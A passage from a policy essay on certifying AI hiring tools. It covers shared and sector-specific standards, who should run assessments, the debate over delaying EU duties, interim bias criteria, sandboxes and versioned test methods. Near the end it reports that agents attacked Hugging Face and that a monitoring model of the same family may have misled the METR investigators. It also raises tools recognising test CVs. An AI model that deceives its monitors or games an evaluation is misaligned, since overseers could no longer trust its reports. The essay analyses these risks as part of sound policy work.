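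Much of this scheme would also work for credit scoring or exam software. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of standards for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. Shared standards work for procedures, but each sector would need its own pass marks and test data.

| Part of the scheme | Rules all sectors could share | What hiring must add |
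|---|---|---|
| Scope | How to describe the use and the population | Occupations, languages and share of applicants interviewed |
| Pass marks | Allowance for chance, and published reasons | The recruiters' result and the 0.80 ratio |
| Test data | Secrecy, sampling and a limit on attempts | CVs graded by recruiters |
| Sample size | The formulas | Which failures count, and how many are acceptable |
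| Human review | Planted errors and a normal workload | Realistic errors, such as penalising part-time work |
| Organisation | EN 18286 and a check of the version in use | Employers' duty to grade rejected CVs |
| Assessors | Statistics, machine learning and proficiency tests | Recruitment and discrimination law |
| Summary, expiry and withdrawal | One format and one public register | Results by sex, age and ethnic group |

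### Who should run the scheme

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give such work to accredited private bodies, public laboratories, sector regulators or independent verifiers licensed by a state.

Industry tends to prefer private bodies. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, asks the EU to base assessments on the international standards for laboratories and certifiers, such as ISO/IEC 17065. A certifier could then use one set of procedures in many countries.

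Singapore has gone furthest in adapting accreditation to AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which was expected to open in the third quarter of 2026, assesses companies that test generative AI and lists recruitment among the fields they could serve. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation examines a company's technical skill, finances and capacity, but warns that the tests do not cover later changes to a system or differences in how a customer uses it. The CV tool's monitoring and retests would have to cover both.

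Private certification can be slow and expensive. The UK government cites a survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the price. *Required evaluations*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, lists expert staff, computing power, and creating and labelling data among the costs of auditing AI.

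For the CV tool, the labelling would probably cost the most. A test with 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men needs about 4,000 CVs if half the applicants are qualified. If two recruiters each spent ten minutes on every CV, the labelling would take about 1,333 hours and cost roughly €53,000 at €40 an hour. If 20 providers shared the labelled CVs, each would pay about €2,700. Competing certifiers have little reason to share their data, which is a good argument for a public laboratory.

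The closest pilot is the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, the national measurement institute. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax (Find a Tender, 2026), and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2026) expects the centre to run for four years from April 2026, so the annual budget is about £2.6 million. The centre will develop performance measures, mainly for highly capable AI, and help companies validate their testing products. The contract does not make it a certifier, but a laboratory of this kind could hold the secret CVs and run the proficiency tests.

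Sector regulators best understand the harm AI can do in their fields. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that several business organisations want existing product laws to govern AI in the sectors those laws cover. This could work for medical software, but no product law covers hiring tools. A labour inspectorate or equality body understands discrimination but would have to recruit testers at public expense, and New York City's experience shows the risk of a regulator not having them.

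California has chosen licensed verifiers under SB 813. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, the policy organisation that sponsored the bill, argued that independent experts could update their standards faster than a regulator could.

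The bill became much weaker before it passed. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January version, in which verifiers would have certified AI systems and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met the standard. The technology association TechNet objected that the bill lacked clear incentives and would create uncertainty in a young industry. Consumer lawyers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed it. The final law contains no certificates for AI systems and requires no company to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The CV tool's provider could therefore ignore the scheme in California, and a provider with a worse tool would have more reason to do so.

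Other American proposals focus on who chooses and pays the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees that companies opt into, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a common fund run by an independent non-profit. Neither proposal has been tried on hiring software.

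Examining advanced AI can cost so much that an assessor comes to depend on the company it examines. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, studied how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The CV tool would need far less computing, so this figure is a poor guide to the price of its certificate.

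No single institution seems suited to all the work. A public authority has the legitimacy to set the pass marks, and a public laboratory can maintain a shared set of test CVs. Accredited private bodies could run the tests, with a neutral office assigning them to providers. The regulator could retest a few certified tools each year. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than the public. Although dividing the work would take more coordination than using a single certifier, it makes it harder for any one body to weaken the whole scheme.

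### Should legal duties wait for standards?

Building such a scheme would take years, and people disagree about what the law should demand in the meantime. Many companies wanted the EU's high-risk duties to wait. *AI omnibus* (2026), a February paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and authorities. Bitkom asked for 24 more months. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance, and that two telecoms associations wanted another year after the standards were ready.

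The argument for waiting is strongest for small providers. A company with ten employees might spend its whole testing budget on one measure of accuracy and then find that the standard requires another. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

Consumer and civil society organisations opposed the delay. In their joint opinion, the EU's data protection bodies (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) supported simpler administration but insisted that it must not weaken protection of fundamental rights. They accepted that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective". Caroli (2025), who worked on the AI Act for the Parliament, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act can apply without standards, which are voluntary. She considered the missing national authorities a bigger obstacle.

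Tying the start date to standards gives companies a reason to delay them. Caroli wrote that if she were a company, she would do her best to delay the standards further. A provider that has already tested its tool gains nothing and may lose customers to cheaper competitors. The committee also has less reason to settle its disputes, although it has more time to write good standards.

EU lawmakers chose fixed dates after the Parliament's committees rejected tying them to standards as too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). Fixed dates apply even if a standard is late, so companies that want the presumption of conformity have a reason to help finish it. But lawmakers have now moved the dates once, and companies may expect them to do so again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that Brussels only gave itself more time.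 A deadline is more credible if regulators can do something useful when it arrives, even without the standards.

If regulators enforce open-ended duties immediately, providers who don't know what test they must meet have an incentive to spend money on lawyers and on documents defending the measure they prefer. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Regulators may also pursue only the easiest cases for fear of losing in court. But this uncertainty makes a standard more valuable to the companies that could help write it.

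### Interim criteria and regulatory sandboxes

Interim criteria could reduce the uncertainty while the science remains unsettled. For hiring tools, a regulator could require every provider to compare selection rates between groups, both among all applicants and among qualified ones, using data on people who were not in the training data. Providers would have to publish both ratios with their margins of error, and the regulator would order corrections only if both ratios were below 0.80 with 95 per cent confidence.

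The CV tool would stay on the market under this interim rule because its ratio for all applicants is 0.83. Its provider would also have to publish the 0.70, and employers could choose another tool. The full scheme would be stricter because the provider must prove that the tool is good enough, whereas under the interim rule the regulator must show that it is clearly bad.

Lenient interim criteria could also remove the pressure to finish the standards. If meeting the interim criteria protected companies from fines indefinitely, providers of mediocre tools would prefer them to anything stricter. The regulator should therefore announce from the start when the criteria will expire or tighten.

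Regulators could also test criteria in sandboxes, the supervised trials that Vietnam's law allows too. The UK's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. For the CV tool, officials and the provider could agree on a test plan, try the tool at two or three employers and find out which measures work in practice.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many companies will want to take part in the sandboxes. They may worry about confidentiality, the authorities cannot relax the rules for them, and a successful trial brings no presumption of conformity. The Act does protect participants from fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, and this protection matters more when the duties are vague. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes could interpret the Act differently, and that companies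 would then look for the most convenient one.

Sandboxes help few companies for the effort they take, and Ahern finds little research on whether they work. Their timing is also a weakness because, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set them up, only four months before the duties for hiring software begin. A sandbox that opened on the last day could complete perhaps one round of trials before those duties begin.

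The sandboxes would be more useful to companies outside them if every authority published its test plans and the problems it met, with trade secrets removed. Other countries could then reuse this material, and the standards committee would have evidence to work with. Without publication, only the provider in the sandbox benefits from the free advice.

### Could a standard come too early?

Once a standard includes a poor method, it can become hard to remove because assessors train in it, providers design their products around it, and courts accept it. The UK government feared that certifying assurance methods now could suggest "consensus where it does not exist" and make those methods harder for companies to update. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain notoriously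 difficult to build. New York City, for example, still requires auditors to use its scoring rate, although it can miss large gaps near the top of a ranking.

Version numbers and expiry dates would limit the damage from flawed test methods. Each certificate would name the version of the test method, such as 1.2, and last for 12 months. When version 2.0 appeared, new applicants would use it at once, and existing certificates would run until they expired. For a few months, assessors could apply both versions to the same tools and compare the results. If a method proved useless, for instance because tools could recognise the test CVs, the authority would withdraw it immediately and order retests.

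Some of the new programmes already work partly like this. Singapore's testing companies must renew their accreditation every year under the current criteria, and California's agency must regularly review its criteria. Frequent renewal costs money, which is another reason to reuse graded CVs. Constant changes to the criteria would also make it hard to compare a tool's results over several years.

The pass marks can change less often than the test methods if they concern outcomes. An auditor can check whether qualified women get interviews as often as qualified men, whether a person, a simple scoring formula or a language model screens the applications. The layout test may not last as long, since a future tool might interview people without reading a CV. A standard should therefore keep the outcome measures in its main text and put the test methods in annexes that a committee can replace quickly.

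Standards written later can go out of date just as early ones can. Caroli cited the speed of AI as an argument against postponement when she asked whether the EU's framework would still be relevant after a two-year delay. A committee that waits for the technology to settle may never start, and even if it finishes in 2029, it will have written its tests for the systems of 2028.

A general-purpose language model can do thousands of tasks, but the CV tool uses it for one, so the assessor only has to test the finished tool on that task. Agents are harder to test. An AI agent for recruitment might write the job advertisement, search for candidates, question them by chat and arrange the interviews. Because an early decision affects all the later ones, each test case has to be a whole recruitment. With 50 applicants in each, the 299 cases would need 14,950 people. Simulated applicants would be cheaper,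 but somebody would first have to show that the agent treats them as it treats real ones.

Methods for examining agents are also immature. METR relied on a model to read more than 70,000 messages in six days. The model was from the same family as the agents METR was investigating, and TNW reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described the tools in use as "unproven and currently flawed".

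A certification scheme doesn't have to cover every product. An assessor could certify the part of an AI hiring agent that ranks CVs, on condition that the employer switches off the rest, and refuse to certify the whole agent until a reliable test exists. Employers could still buy the full version where the law allowed it, but its provider could not advertise it as certified.
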